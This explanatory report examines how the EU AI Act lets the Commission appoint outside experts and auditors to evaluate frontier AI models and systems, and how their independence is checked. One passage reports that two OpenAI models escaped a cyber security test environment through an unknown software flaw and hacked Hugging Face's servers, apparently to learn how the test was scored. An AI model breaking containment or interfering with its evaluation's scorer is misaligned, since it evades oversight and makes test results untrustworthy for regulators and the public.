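# Outside experts and auditors in the regulation of frontier AI, and the limits on using what they find

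## Who inspects frontier AI, and why outsiders are needed

A few companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, and governments have begun to supervise them, as they already supervise banks and aircraft makers. Few public authorities employ enough people who can examine an advanced AI model, so some laws let the authority appoint outside experts. Others require the company to hire an auditor, or leave part of the checking to private certifiers. The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) contains some of the most detailed rules of this kind. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the Act against the companies that develop large models.

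### Models, systems and tests

Definitions of "frontier" differ. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for general-purpose models and systems whose performance is at most a year behind the best available, so a model stops counting as frontier as better ones appear.

The AI Act uses steadier categories. A general-purpose AI model can perform a wide range of tasks and be built into many products. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) gives OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3 and Mistral Large 3 as examples. The most capable of these models fall into a stricter class because they carry "systemic risk" (the Act's term for the risk of large-scale harm). According to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that publishes a guide to the Act, the law presumes that a model is capable enough for this class once its training has taken more than 10^25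 floating-point operations (elementary arithmetic steps). A model over this threshold stays over it even when a rival releases a better one. The provider (the company that develops the model and places it on the market) must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will.

An AI system is the product people use, such as ChatGPT, and a model such as GPT-5 is one part of it. The product adds instructions, filters and often tools such as web search, so testing the model alone can give the wrong answer about the product. The test may miss a danger that arises only when the model has tools, or exaggerate one that the filters would stop. Brundage and colleagues call judging the whole from one part an abstraction error. They propose that auditors also examine the company's information security, its internal use of its own models and how it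 makes safety decisions.

Who enforces the AI Act also depends on whether the rules concern a model or a system. The Commission alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models. Responsibility for systems is split, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Commission's AI Office covers systems whose provider also made the underlying model, and systems inside the very large online platforms and search engines designated under the EU's Digital Services Act. Of the remaining systems, the European Data Protection Supervisor covers those used by EU institutions, and national authorities cover the others. So if a small firm builds a recruitment tool on another company's model, a national authority supervises the tool and the AI Office supervises the maker of the model. The Act also provides for outsiders separately,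 with Article 92(2) covering experts who evaluate models and Article 75a(7) covering experts and auditors who examine certain systems.

An evaluation is a test of what a model or system can do, what risks it poses and whether it complies with the law. Testers usually start from a particular danger, such as a model helping an unskilled person break into a company's network. They write tasks that would reveal the ability, place the model in a closed computing environment with the tools an attacker would have, let it run and score the outcome. They then have to interpret the score, because the tasks may not resemble real attacks, or the model might have done better with more time and different instructions.

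In July 2026, OpenAI was running one such test, a cyber security evaluation, when two of its models broke out of the test environment. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the models exploited a previously unknown flaw in third-party software to reach the internet, then hacked into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Stan described the break-in as an attempt to cheat on the evaluation. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, investigated and reported in August 2026 that the models seemed mainly to be after information on how the scoring worked. On either account, anyone running such a test must be able to contain the model as well as question it, and must check whether a good score reflects the ability being tested or interference with the scorer.

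### The European timetable

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The AI Act entered into force |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of providers of general-purpose models began to apply |
| 27 July 2026 | Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which amends the Act, entered into force |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's enforcement powers over those providers began |
| 10 August 2026 | Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755, with detailed rules on model evaluations and experts, entered into force |

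News reports often confused these dates. At the end of July 2026, for example, the news agency AP wrote that the Act would come into force that Sunday, although it had already been in force for two years. The first recital of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives the 2024 date and describes the staggered start of the Act's rules. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* gives the date that amendment took effect.

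The Commission has been able to enforce providers' duties since 2 August 2026, a year after those duties took effect. It can demand documents, evaluate models, order corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Providers of models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* dates the detailed rules on experts to 10 August. The Commission therefore had the power to appoint outside evaluators for models eight days before it had a procedure for selecting them.

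### Why the AI Office looks outside

Press reports from the week before enforcement began differ on the AI Office's staff numbers. The fullest breakdown, which a Commission official gave to Soares (2026) for *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, lists 145 staff in six teams, including 38 in AI safety and 34 in regulation and compliance. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* (2026) put those two teams at 71 together, one fewer than the official's figures. Stan put the unit that evaluates models at 36 people, and the Croatian news site tportal, drawing on Politico in *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, counted 37 officials in what it called unit A3. The counts of 36, 37 and 38 almost certainly describe the same AI safety unit at slightly different moments.

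AP reported that the EU was expanding the office "with an additional 38 people" who would begin monitoring AI companies. The Commission had proposed 38 extra posts, but Soares noted that they depended on the EU's 2027 budget, and Politis expected about 40 new positions to open during 2027. AP was probably reporting these future posts as if the people were about to start, though it may have mistaken the 38 people already in the AI safety team for new hires. Under either explanation, the office would not gain 38 inspectors in August 2026.

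The unit does not seem to have grown much since. Before enforcement began, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said in a parliamentary reply that it already had over 40 people (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). The latest count is about 40, from a New York Times article of 27 September cited in Uuk (2026), *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. The European Parliament has adopted the 2027 budget, according to The Brussels Times' *EU boosts 2027 budget to €211.5b, with key research, energy focus*, but the increases listed there, for research, transport, border management and other programmes, do not show whether the AI Office got its 38 new posts.

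Critics had asked for far more staff. Pour Demain, a think tank, recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted at least 200 in the compliance and safety units, as Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported. The two units together have fewer than half of either number. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, an AI risk non-profit, told Soares that an office this small should concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models.

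More posts would not fully solve the problem, because the people are hard to find and keep. The AI safety unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 to the end of 2025, according to tportal, and the public sector struggles to match what leading researchers earn in industry. The unit's lead on AI safety came from Google. Another member, who had done safety evaluations for OpenAI as an outside contractor in 2023, joined the Commission in early 2025 and has since left. Transformer found that at least two staff members had moved to Britain's AI Security Institute, which began with £100 million, more than double the AI Office's €46.5 million.

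The range of subjects adds to the problem. The Commission's list of systemic risks includes chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, loss of control over a model and threats to fundamental rights. Virkkunen said most of the AI safety unit has a technical background, particularly in cyber security. That helps with a test like the one that reached Hugging Face, but much less with judging whether a model's answers would get a would-be poisoner past the laboratory step where most amateurs fail. Judging that takes someone who has done the laboratory work. An authority may need such a person for a few weeks a year and could hardly justify a permanent post in every specialism.

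A regulator could leave the testing to the companies, which have the staff. Brundage and colleagues object that companies would then be assessing themselves, and that outsiders cannot check those assessments using public information alone. Published results seldom show the exact conditions of a test or whether a company softened or withheld bad findings. Some developers give independent testers deeper access, but usually under one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. The developer can also influence the timing and scope of the tests and what the testers publish. An expert whom the regulator appoints does not depend on the company's consent in the same way.

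The AI Office already has some outside help. A scientific panel of 60 independent experts, which first met in 2026, advises it and can alert it to systemic risks. The office has also appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as lead scientific adviser. But qualified outsiders are scarce too. Lawfare describes the pool of independent evaluators qualified to assess frontier models as even smaller than the unit itself. Brundage and colleagues, who favour a large private auditing profession, say that expanding it quickly without losing quality is among the most urgent problems to solve. The careers of the AI Office's own recruits also suggest that many of the people who know how to test these models probably learned while working at or for the companies that make them.

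### Three arrangements

The word "auditor" covers people in very different positions. They differ in who chooses them, who pays them, who receives their report and who decides how to act on it.

In the first arrangement, the regulator appoints the expert. Under the AI Act, the European Commission picks the expert who evaluates a general-purpose model on its behalf, and the Commission decides whether the provider has broken the law. The articles on experts in the Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) do not specify who pays the expert, but they allow the Commission to recruit through a procedure in the EU's financial rules, which suggests that the money comes from the EU budget.

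In the second, the company hires the auditor because the law requires an audit, as with the yearly audit of a listed company's accounts. The company selects a firm, pays it and deals with it throughout, and the firm gives an opinion that investors and authorities may rely on. Brundage and colleagues want something similar for frontier AI, with full reports going to the company's board and executives and in some cases to regulators, and a summary or redacted version to the public. They see a danger in companies paying their own auditors, and call for urgent work on arrangements that would make auditors less dependent on the companies they examine.

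The third is certification by a private body, which the AI Act uses for some high-risk AI systems, those that could seriously affect health, safety or fundamental rights. Marcelin describes how a national authority designates private organisations as competent to assess such systems, and how these "notified bodies" then assess each system before it reaches the market. A notified body must be independent of the provider. In EU product law, the provider normally picks the body and pays its fee. The scheme does not cover general-purpose models.

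| | Who chooses | Who pays | Who receives the report | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator-appointed expert | The authority | Usually the authority, though some laws send the bill to the company | The authority | The authority |
| Company-hired auditor | The company | The company | The company, and others where the law so provides | The company on what to fix, the authority on any sanction |
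| Notified body | The provider, from bodies the state has designated | The provider | The provider, with information to authorities | The body on the certificate, the authority on later action |

The last column matters most for a finding's weight. A regulator-appointed expert supplies evidence, which officials can reject. A notified body grants or refuses the certificate itself, so a mistake can let an unsafe product go on sale before any official has looked at it. A national market surveillance authority can still examine the product afterwards.

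### Secrecy and purpose limitation

People who inspect a frontier model learn things that competitors and attackers would like to know. Professional secrecy governs who may learn this information, and a separate rule, purpose limitation, governs what those who lawfully hold it may do with it.

The rules on fines in Implementing Regulation 2026/1755 give outside experts access to confidential documents and limit how they can use them. A provider facing a fine has a right to see the Commission's file, which may contain other companies' business secrets. The Commission therefore shows the full documents only to named lawyers, economists and technical experts from outside the provider. Under Article 8(3)(d), these advisers may not share the contents with anyone who has not signed the terms of disclosure, and may use them only for the case at hand or related proceedings under the AI Act.

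If one of these experts uses a rival's test results from the file to improve her own product without telling anyone, she has kept them secret but broken the limit on use. An official who leaks the same results to a journalist to speed up the case has breached secrecy, even though he may well be serving the purpose for which the Commission collected the information. Neither rule is absolute, since the Commission may disclose and use what it needs to prove an infringement.

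A purpose limit restrains an authority less when the law defines the purpose more broadly. Article 75a(8) of the AI Act refers to the purpose of the Regulation as a whole, while the rule for a provider's outside advisers refers to one case and related cases. Under the broader limit, officials could plausibly use a finding from one AI Act investigation in another. A limit tied to a single inquiry would prevent this, even if both investigations concerned the same company and model.

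## The power to appoint outside experts and auditors

The AI Act provides for outsiders in two separate procedures, under Article 75a(7) for AI systems and Article 92(2) for general-purpose AI models, and their role differs somewhat between the two. A company that makes both a model and the chatbot running on it can be subject to both procedures at once.

### The route for AI systems

The AI Office must first have authority over the system. Before July 2026, Article 75(1) let it supervise a system whose provider had also developed the underlying model, but did not make it the only supervisor (older text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 75 Mutual Assistance, Market Surveillance and Control of General-Purpose AI Systems*). The text as amended in July 2026, which the Future of Life Institute publishes, gives the AI Office exclusive competence over these systems. It also applies when the model and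 the system come from different companies in the same group, so a provider cannot avoid the AI Office by splitting them between subsidiaries.

Other authorities still supervise some systems built on a provider's own model. These include AI in regulated products such as medical devices, AI that helps run critical infrastructure such as power grids, and AI for use in courts. They also include certain systems that police forces, border authorities and financial institutions provide. The AI Office's exclusive power normally covers only providers, not deployers (organisations that use a system in their own work). If an employer uses a chatbot to screen job applicants, a national authority supervises the employer while the AI Office supervises the chatbot's maker.

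A case can start on the AI Office's own initiative, with a complaint, or with a national authority that suspects an infringement. The national authority must give its reasons, and the AI Office then has four months to say whether it will act. Once the AI Office has reasonable grounds to suspect non-compliance, it may formally open an investigation, and must notify the company. It can also use its powers before formally opening an investigation.

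Article 75a(1) takes many of those powers from Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, the EU's general law on product checks. That law lets authorities buy a product under a false name and take it apart to look for faults. For a chatbot, this would probably mean opening an ordinary account and testing the service as a customer sees it.

The AI Office can also ask the company for information, either by simple request or by formal decision. A company may decline a simple request, but it risks a fine if it gives a wrong or misleading answer. It must answer a request made by formal decision, though it can challenge that decision before the Court of Justice. The AI Office can impose daily penalties on a company that still refuses.

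Officials may inspect remotely or on site. On site, they may enter business premises, examine and copy records, question staff and seal rooms. If the company obstructs them, the national authority must help, with police support if necessary. Some countries require a judge's permission for an on-site inspection. The judge may check that the planned measures are not arbitrary or excessive, but may not review whether the inspection is necessary.

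The power to enter covers only premises in the EU, so officials could not use it to enter a laboratory in San Francisco. Article 75a(6) partly makes up for this by letting the AI Office order a company to give access to its AI systems, explain them and keep relevant data, with no similar territorial limit.

Under Article 75a(7), the AI Office may appoint "independent external experts and auditors" to help it monitor compliance and to supply particular expertise. It may also borrow experts, auditors and whole investigative teams from national authorities, if those authorities agree. The provision does not require an open investigation or even a suspicion. For example, the AI Office could appoint an interface design specialist to check whether chatbots make it clear enough to users that they are talking to a machine. The Act does not define "auditor", so the word probably covers people who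 examine a company's records and procedures as well as people who test its product.

### The route for models

*Article 88* requires the Commission to entrust enforcement of the rules for models to the AI Office. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* calls informal technical compliance dialogues with providers a "first tool of choice" and reserves the formal powers for when these are not enough.

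The first formal step is usually a request for information under Article 91. According to a law-firm commentary on Mondaq, the Commission can demand the documentation that providers must keep and any other information it needs to judge whether they comply. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and warn of possible fines. The scientific panel can also ask the Commission to send a request when the panel needs information for its own work.

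The AI Office may then evaluate the model itself, on either of two grounds. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows an evaluation to check a provider's compliance where the information gathered under Article 91 "is insufficient". For example, if a provider reports that its model failed to break into a test network but cannot show how many attempts the model had or which tools it could use, the AI Office would have good reason to repeat the test.

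The other ground is the investigation of systemic risks. It applies only to models with systemic risk, and the AI Office can use it without first sending an Article 91 request. Article 92 mentions one likely trigger, a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, which is a formal warning about a particular model. The kinds of trigger are not limited to this one, because Article 92 introduces it with the words "in particular". Others could include an incident report or a finding by an outside researcher.

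On either ground, the AI Office must first consult the AI Board, which consists of representatives of the member states, but it does not need the Board's consent. The Commission may then appoint independent experts, including members of the scientific panel, to carry out the evaluation on its behalf. These experts must meet the criteria for panel members. A separate decision sets out what access to the model the provider must give.

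The European Commission's Implementing Regulation 2026/1755, which sets out the procedure, allows all this to happen before the Commission opens proceedings that could lead to a fine. In urgent cases the Commission may also order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, based on a provisional finding of infringement. It could therefore block a provider's product launch because of an expert's early results, long before any final decision.

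### A chatbot on its maker's own model

Suppose a company sells a chatbot that runs on its own model, which is powerful enough to count as a model with systemic risk. Users discover that the chatbot will turn holiday photographs of their colleagues into realistic nude images. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has prohibited providers from placing such a system on the market if this result is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible and the system lacks adequate safeguards. Whether the company has complied depends on the product, including its filters and the company's response to reported misuse. The AI Office would investigate under Article 75a, and an expert appointed under Article 75a(7) could help it test how easily users get past the filters.

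Suppose security researchers find that the same model, once connected to hacking tools, can find and exploit unknown flaws in corporate networks. Whether the company properly assessed and reduced this risk is a question about the model. The AI Office would ask for the company's test records under Article 91 and might then appoint an expert under Article 92(2) to test the model without the chatbot's filters, since those filters might hide the ability from ordinary users but leave it available to another business that builds on the model.

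Both routes would apply if someone used the chatbot to attack a hospital's network. Better filters might be enough if the filters failed, but the company might have to change the model or its release if the model had become more capable than the company assumed in its risk assessment. Neither provision stops the AI Office from choosing the same person for both jobs, but it would need to make two appointments because the model route has conditions that the system route lacks.

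| | AI systems, Article 75a(7) | General-purpose AI models, Article 92(2) |
|---|---|---|
| When an appointment is possible | During any monitoring or investigation within the AI Office's competence | When the AI Office evaluates a model on one of the two grounds |
| Consultation or consent | Consent of the national authority, if its staff take part | Consultation of the AI Board |
| Who may be appointed | Independent external experts and auditors, and staff of national authorities | Independent experts, including scientific panel members |
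| The task | To assist monitoring and supply expertise | To carry out the evaluation on the Commission's behalf |
| Procedure for appointment | None in Implementing Regulation 2026/1755 | Implementing Regulation 2026/1755 |

Article 75a(7) names the AI Office as the appointing body, while Article 92(2) names the Commission. The difference has no legal effect, because the definition reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 75a* treats every reference to the AI Office as a reference to the Commission.

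The description of the task matters more. An expert under Article 92(2) performs the Commission's evaluation, so the Commission is responsible for her methods as if they were its own. An expert under Article 75a(7) helps officials who remain in charge of the monitoring. In practice, both experts may run very similar tests, and officials decide how to act on the results. The distinction would matter most if a company challenged something the expert had personally done, for example during an inspection.

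### Wording from platform law

Article 75a(7) of the AI Act draws on two earlier EU laws. Article 72(2) of the Digital Services Act, the 2022 law on online platforms, lets the Commission appoint "independent external experts and auditors", as well as experts and auditors from national authorities, to assist its monitoring and provide specific expertise. Article 26(2) of the Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest technology companies as "gatekeepers", has almost the same clause. The AI Act's version adds the investigative teams.

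There is little public information on how the Commission has used the two older clauses. Its best-known technical help under the Digital Services Act comes from the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, which it launched in 2023 inside its own Joint Research Centre. The centre's researchers are Commission staff, so their work is not an example of an outside appointment. The yearly audits of large platforms under Article 37 of the same Act are not an example either, because the platforms choose and pay the auditors.

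The Commission's proposal of November 2025 would have left the details of the AI Office's enforcement powers over AI systems to a later implementing act, but Parliament and the member states wrote them into the law itself, in Article 75a. In February 2026, the Council of the EU's *Second Presidency compromise text* (2026) already stressed the need to divide supervision clearly between EU and national authorities, though the passage most directly on this point concerns regulatory sandboxes, the supervised schemes in which companies try out new AI systems.

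The Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026) contains comments from twenty-one governments. In the general remarks, Denmark wanted the amendment to concentrate on extending deadlines, and Finland warned that new topics would push its adoption closer to August. Germany called its views preliminary because it was still examining the proposal. On 16 June, Parliament adopted a single compromise amendment reflecting what the institutions had already agreed (Council of the EU, 2026). The law took effect less than six weeks later.

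The final text contains some drafting slips. Article 75(2a) refers to paragraph 1a for the help that national authorities owe the AI Office, but that duty is in paragraph 1b. Two provisions let a national authority ask the AI Office to take up a case, but only one sets a deadline for the reply. These slips are a reason for caution when interpreting the omission of a phrase.

### Experts at the door

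Article 75a(4) gives "the officials of the AI Office" the powers to enter premises, copy records and question staff during inspections, and an outside expert is not an official.

The Digital Services Act is clearer. Its Article 69(2) gives inspection powers to officials and to "other accompanying persons authorised by the Commission". Article 69(3) allows the experts and auditors appointed under Article 72(2) to assist with inspections, and Article 69(5) lets them ask for explanations of algorithms and question key staff. The Digital Markets Act also allows appointed experts to assist with inspections.

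A company that wanted to keep an expert out would note that the legislators copied the appointment clause from platform law but omitted the matching clause on inspections. The next paragraph of the AI Act, on inspections by national authorities, covers officials "as well as those authorised or appointed by them", so the drafters knew how to include other people. EU courts also protect business premises against arbitrary intrusion, which makes it risky to infer a right of entry from the Act's silence.

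The AI Office could reply that Article 75a(7) allows experts to assist it in exercising its competences generally, which include inspection. No provision forbids an official from bringing an adviser. The omission may also be an accident, given the signs of hurried drafting.

The safest reading is that an expert may help plan the inspection, advise the officials and study the copies they bring back. The expert probably could not insist on entering or require an employee to answer questions. This is a disadvantage because an official who is told by an engineer that the logs of a test no longer exist may simply write that down, when an expert may know where the company's software would have stored a second copy.

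The Act may still give outside experts a way to enter premises. Under Article 75a(5), the AI Office can ask a national authority to inspect premises on its territory. The people that authority appoints act under national law, so whether an outside expert may enter would depend on the country.

On-site inspections may matter less for AI than for older industries, since officials can examine much of the evidence remotely. The enforcement provisions for models include no power to enter premises, so an expert evaluating a model under Article 92(2) might receive access to its source code but have no right to visit the developer's offices.

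### What the Commission cannot hand over

The Commission can lawfully appoint an expert only if it does not give away powers that it must exercise itself. Two older cases set the limits.

In 2004 the Commission fined Microsoft €497 million for abusing its dominant position and ordered it to share technical information with competitors. The decision also required Microsoft to propose and pay for a "monitoring trustee", an independent specialist to monitor its compliance. The trustee was to have access to Microsoft's documents, premises, employees and source code independently of the Commission. The Commission later chose Neil Barrett, a computer scientist, from candidates Microsoft had suggested.

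In 2007 the Court of First Instance, now called the General Court, upheld most of the decision but annulled the part on the trustee (Case T-201/04). The court accepted that the Commission could take advice from an outside expert while checking whether Microsoft complied. But the trustee's role went much further, because he could use investigative powers on his own initiative and without any time limit. Competition law at the time did not allow the Commission to give such powers to a third party or to charge Microsoft for the monitoring.

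*Meroni*, a 1958 judgment, concerns discretion more directly. The High Authority, the predecessor of today's Commission, had let two private bodies run a scrap metal fund and calculate what steelmakers had to pay into it. Meroni, an Italian steel company, challenged its bill. The Court of Justice held that an authority may delegate clearly defined executive tasks that it can strictly supervise, but not wide discretion, which would let the outside body make policy choices in place of the authority responsible for them.

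The court has since been more lenient towards EU agencies. In 2014 it upheld the European Securities and Markets Authority's power to ban short selling in emergencies, because the legislation set precise conditions and courts could review the bans. That judgment is less helpful to a private consultant or a university laboratory, because the judges relied partly on the fact that the EU legislature had created the agency.

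The AI Act answers the main objection in *Microsoft*. Parliament and the Council have written the appointment powers into law, so the Commission does not have to infer them. The law also leaves the compulsory powers with the Commission. The Commission itself requests access to a model under Article 92, and the AI Office orders access to a system under Article 75a(6). The law also expressly allows some enforcement costs to be recovered from companies that break the rules on AI systems. The AI Office could still recreate the problem through a careless contract, such as one that let an expert demand any documents she liked for as long as she thought useful. The contract should set the questions and an end date, and require an official to approve each new demand on the company.

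*Meroni* raises a harder problem, because technical findings and policy choices are difficult to separate. An expert may report that a model completed 12 of 40 attack tasks. The Commission then decides whether that is an unacceptable risk and whether to restrict the model. But the result depends partly on how the expert set up the test. With a larger computing budget or better tools, the model might have completed 25 tasks. If officials cannot follow those choices, the expert may in effect be making the Commission's decision.

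In *Pfizer Animal Health* (2002), a case about antibiotics in animal feed, the EU's Court of First Instance held that scientific advisers lack the democratic legitimacy to exercise public authority. EU institutions may follow expert advice, but they must understand it well enough to make their own decision and explain it. For the AI Office, this means that outside experts can add to the abilities of its small safety unit but cannot replace it, so the office needs at least a few people who could have designed the experts' tests themselves.

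Certification of some high-risk systems comes closest to the limit. Under Article 75(1e), the AI Office is responsible for checking certain systems in its remit before they reach the market, mainly biometric systems that need third-party assessment. The Commission must entrust these checks to notified bodies, which act on its behalf, and the Commission can withdraw the task at once from a body that performs badly. The Act's requirements for high-risk systems give notified bodies criteria to apply, as *Meroni* requires, but some of them, such as an "appropriate" level of accuracy, leave much to the body's judgement. A company that failed its assessment could argue that the body had exercised a discretion belonging to the Commission. Detailed technical standards and a serious review by the AI Office would weaken that argument.

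### From August to December 2026

The AI Office has so far used the early steps of the procedure for models. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, who represents model providers in dealings with the office. The commentary on Mondaq gives 29 August, which is probably the date of the announcement, since Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reported that Virkkunen posted about the requests on LinkedIn that weekend.

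One set of questions dealt with safety and security, including how companies had used outside evaluators and how they monitored their models after release. The other dealt with copyright and summaries of training data. Mondaq reported more than 30 recipients for the copyright set alone, and Boursorama gave the same figure for all the requests, which suggests that few companies were asked about safety, or that those companies were also asked about copyright.

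Whether the companies had to reply is less clear than most reports implied. Mondaq's commentary calls the requests legally binding, but Mätzler notes that they were titled "Simple request for information". In the procedure for AI systems, a company may decline a simple request. Article 91 makes no such distinction for models, and a provider that ignores a request risks a fine. The text therefore favours Mondaq's view, although a reluctant provider could cite the title to argue that it need not reply.

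The questions about outside evaluators concerned people hired by the companies, not by the AI Office. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports Virkkunen as saying that the AI Act obliges providers of very capable models to have outside experts test them. This somewhat overstates the Act. Article 55 requires these providers to evaluate their models, but the more specific commitment to use independent outsiders comes from the code of practice, which most of the relevant providers have signed.

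etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that in September the Commission was also building secure test environments so that it could examine advanced models itself. An outside expert would need a well-isolated computer to work on, given the escape that led to the attack on Hugging Face.

By October attention had turned to that attack and to similar incidents at Anthropic. The Commission had only asked the two companies for information and had found no infringement, as Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* pointed out, although Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the EU as investigating them. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* also called it an investigation, and reported that the scientific panel would support the AI Office. On 6 November the AI Office sent both companies further questions about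 how many incidents had occurred, which models were involved and what had happened in Europe. Virkkunen told ECO that officials were still analysing the earlier answers and could still open investigations.

The incidents also raise doubt about whether the AI Office could order an evaluation of an unreleased model. The AI Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, though not testing in real-world conditions. Some lawyers therefore think the Act does not cover a model that escapes from a laboratory test. A Commission official told reporters that the Act does apply once such a model escapes and affects the EU market, which the official said had happened with Hugging Face. If a court rejected that view, the Commission could still evaluate models already on sale, but it might have no power to send an expert to examine an unreleased model that had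 caused damage.

As far as the public record shows, the European Commission had neither begun an evaluation under Article 92 nor appointed an expert under either route by early December 2026. It was still collecting ideas on how to do such work. Its *Call for participants*, published on 27 November, invited experts to a workshop in January 2027 on "embedded evaluation", in which outside evaluators work with a provider's internal models, systems and staff over an extended period, with access like an employee's.

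An embedded evaluator would be rather like Microsoft's trustee. The 2007 judgment does not prevent such an arrangement if the provider agrees to it. If the Commission wanted to impose one, Article 92 would provide a much firmer legal basis for a defined evaluation with a deadline than for a permanent observer who chose what to examine.

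## How experts are selected and their independence checked

An evaluation under Article 92(2) of the AI Act can lead to a fine or to a model leaving the European market, so the Commission needs evaluators who understand these models and have no stake in the result. Articles 3 and 4 of Implementing Regulation 2026/1755 cover how the Commission finds them and checks their ties to industry. By early December 2026, it had chosen a panel of advisers and at least one testing contractor.

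### Calls, lists and contracts

Under its regulation, the European Commission ordinarily selects experts through a public call for expressions of interest. It publishes its criteria, candidates apply, and it appoints someone who meets the criteria. It can also use a call to draw up a standing list and later pick experts from it without a further selection procedure, which could save months in an urgent case. But the Commission still has to assess an expert's independence at the time of appointment, since a candidate may have taken work from a provider after joining the list.

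The Commission can also appoint members of the scientific panel directly, because they were already selected through a separate public call. Or it can award a contract through a procurement procedure under Article 167 of the Financial Regulation, the general law on how EU institutions spend money. Procurement suits work that needs a team and equipment, such as testing a model's hacking skills on hundreds of simulated networks. The panel or a list would be simpler if the Commission needed a toxicologist for a few weeks.

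The European Commission does not appear to have published a call for Article 92(2) evaluators or a standing list of them. The AI Office has a Network of Evaluators, but according to the Commission, organisations joined it by consenting when they took part in workshops in December 2024 or April 2025. Membership therefore does not show that officials have checked an organisation's independence.

The AI Office has gone further with procurement. The EU AI Act Newsletter reported on a €9.08 million tender for technical assistance in monitoring compliance and assessing the risks of general-purpose models, partly under Article 92. Four of its six lots cover risks on the Commission's list: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, cyber risks, manipulation, and loss of control. A fifth covers "sociotechnical" risks, which arise from how people and institutions use a model. For each of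 these five lots, the contractor runs workshops on how harm could occur, develops evaluation tools, writes a reference procedure for assessing the risk, and monitors the risk over time. The sixth lot is for software to test AI agents, which carry out tasks with little human direction.

In November 2026 a consortium led by the consulting firm Capgemini won what appears to be the cyber offence lot. Its other members are the consultancy Wavestone and LNE, France's national testing laboratory. ITPro's *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment* reports that Capgemini will build evaluation tools and carry out technical assessments on demand. ITPro suggested that the programme could lead to mandatory audits before companies release powerful models in the EU. That would probably need new legislation, since the AI Act does not require companies to get the Commission's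 approval before releasing a model.

The contract does not by itself make these firms independent experts under Article 92(2). They can model risks and build tools without access to any provider's model. If the Commission wanted them to evaluate a particular model on its behalf, it would also have to apply the independence test, which a large consultancy could find difficult to pass. Such firms often sell services built on the leading models, and one that develops AI tools under its own name may itself be a provider of AI systems. LNE may have fewer such ties, though testing laboratories also have paying customers.

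### Weighing an expert's ties

Experts must be independent of every provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, including companies that have nothing to do with the evaluation. To judge this, the Commission must take into account:

- any shared ownership, governance, management, personnel or resources
- earlier appointments to carry out evaluations for the Commission
- contracts with the provider concerned or any other provider, over at least the 12 months before the evaluation

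None of these factors automatically disqualifies an expert. A laboratory's subsidiary would almost certainly not count as independent, while a researcher who once gave a paid talk at a laboratory probably would. But the Commission cannot appoint an expert if it concludes that she depends on a provider, even if nobody else has her skills.

"Resources" could include free computing time or free use of a provider's models, which many researchers need for their own work. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* that this kind of dependence matters as much as formal ties. In a study of twelve African evaluation projects, they found that evaluators who designed their own tests but did not control the computing power, funding and model access those tests required were at most partly independent. The sample is small and comes from a region where computing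 power is especially scarce, so it is weak evidence about a well-funded European laboratory. The same dependence could still arise there, because an order under Article 92 secures access for one evaluation, while the expert may need the same provider's goodwill for her next research project.

It is less obvious why earlier work for the Commission should affect an expert's independence from a provider. The concern may be that an expert who has already evaluated a company's model would hesitate to contradict her own findings. Repeated appointments could also make her dependent on the Commission, but that is a different problem from dependence on a provider. Officials could equally count a good record in earlier evaluations in her favour.

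Every appointed expert must make a declaration of interest covering anything that could reasonably appear to compromise her independence. This includes personal shareholdings, which Article 3(1) does not list among its factors. The declaration is modelled on the one for scientific panel members, and the form attached to the European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) shows how detailed such a declaration can be.

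Applicants to the panel had to declare jobs, consultancy, unpaid posts and research funding from the past five years, including funding that went to their institution. They also had to declare patents, testimony given on behalf of an interested organisation, and the relevant interests of spouses, children and parents. Current investments had to be declared if they were worth more than €10,000 in any one company with an interest in the field, or carried at least 5% of the votes. Someone with €9,000 of shares in a chip maker could answer no to the question on investments, but might still disclose the shares under a final question about anything else that could seem to undermine independence.

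### An evaluator whom a rival paid

Suppose the Commission wants a company that tests models for cyber risks to evaluate a model made by laboratory A. Laboratory B, a competitor of A, paid the company for a test eight months ago. The Commission must consider that contract because Article 3(1) covers contracts with any provider in the previous 12 months.

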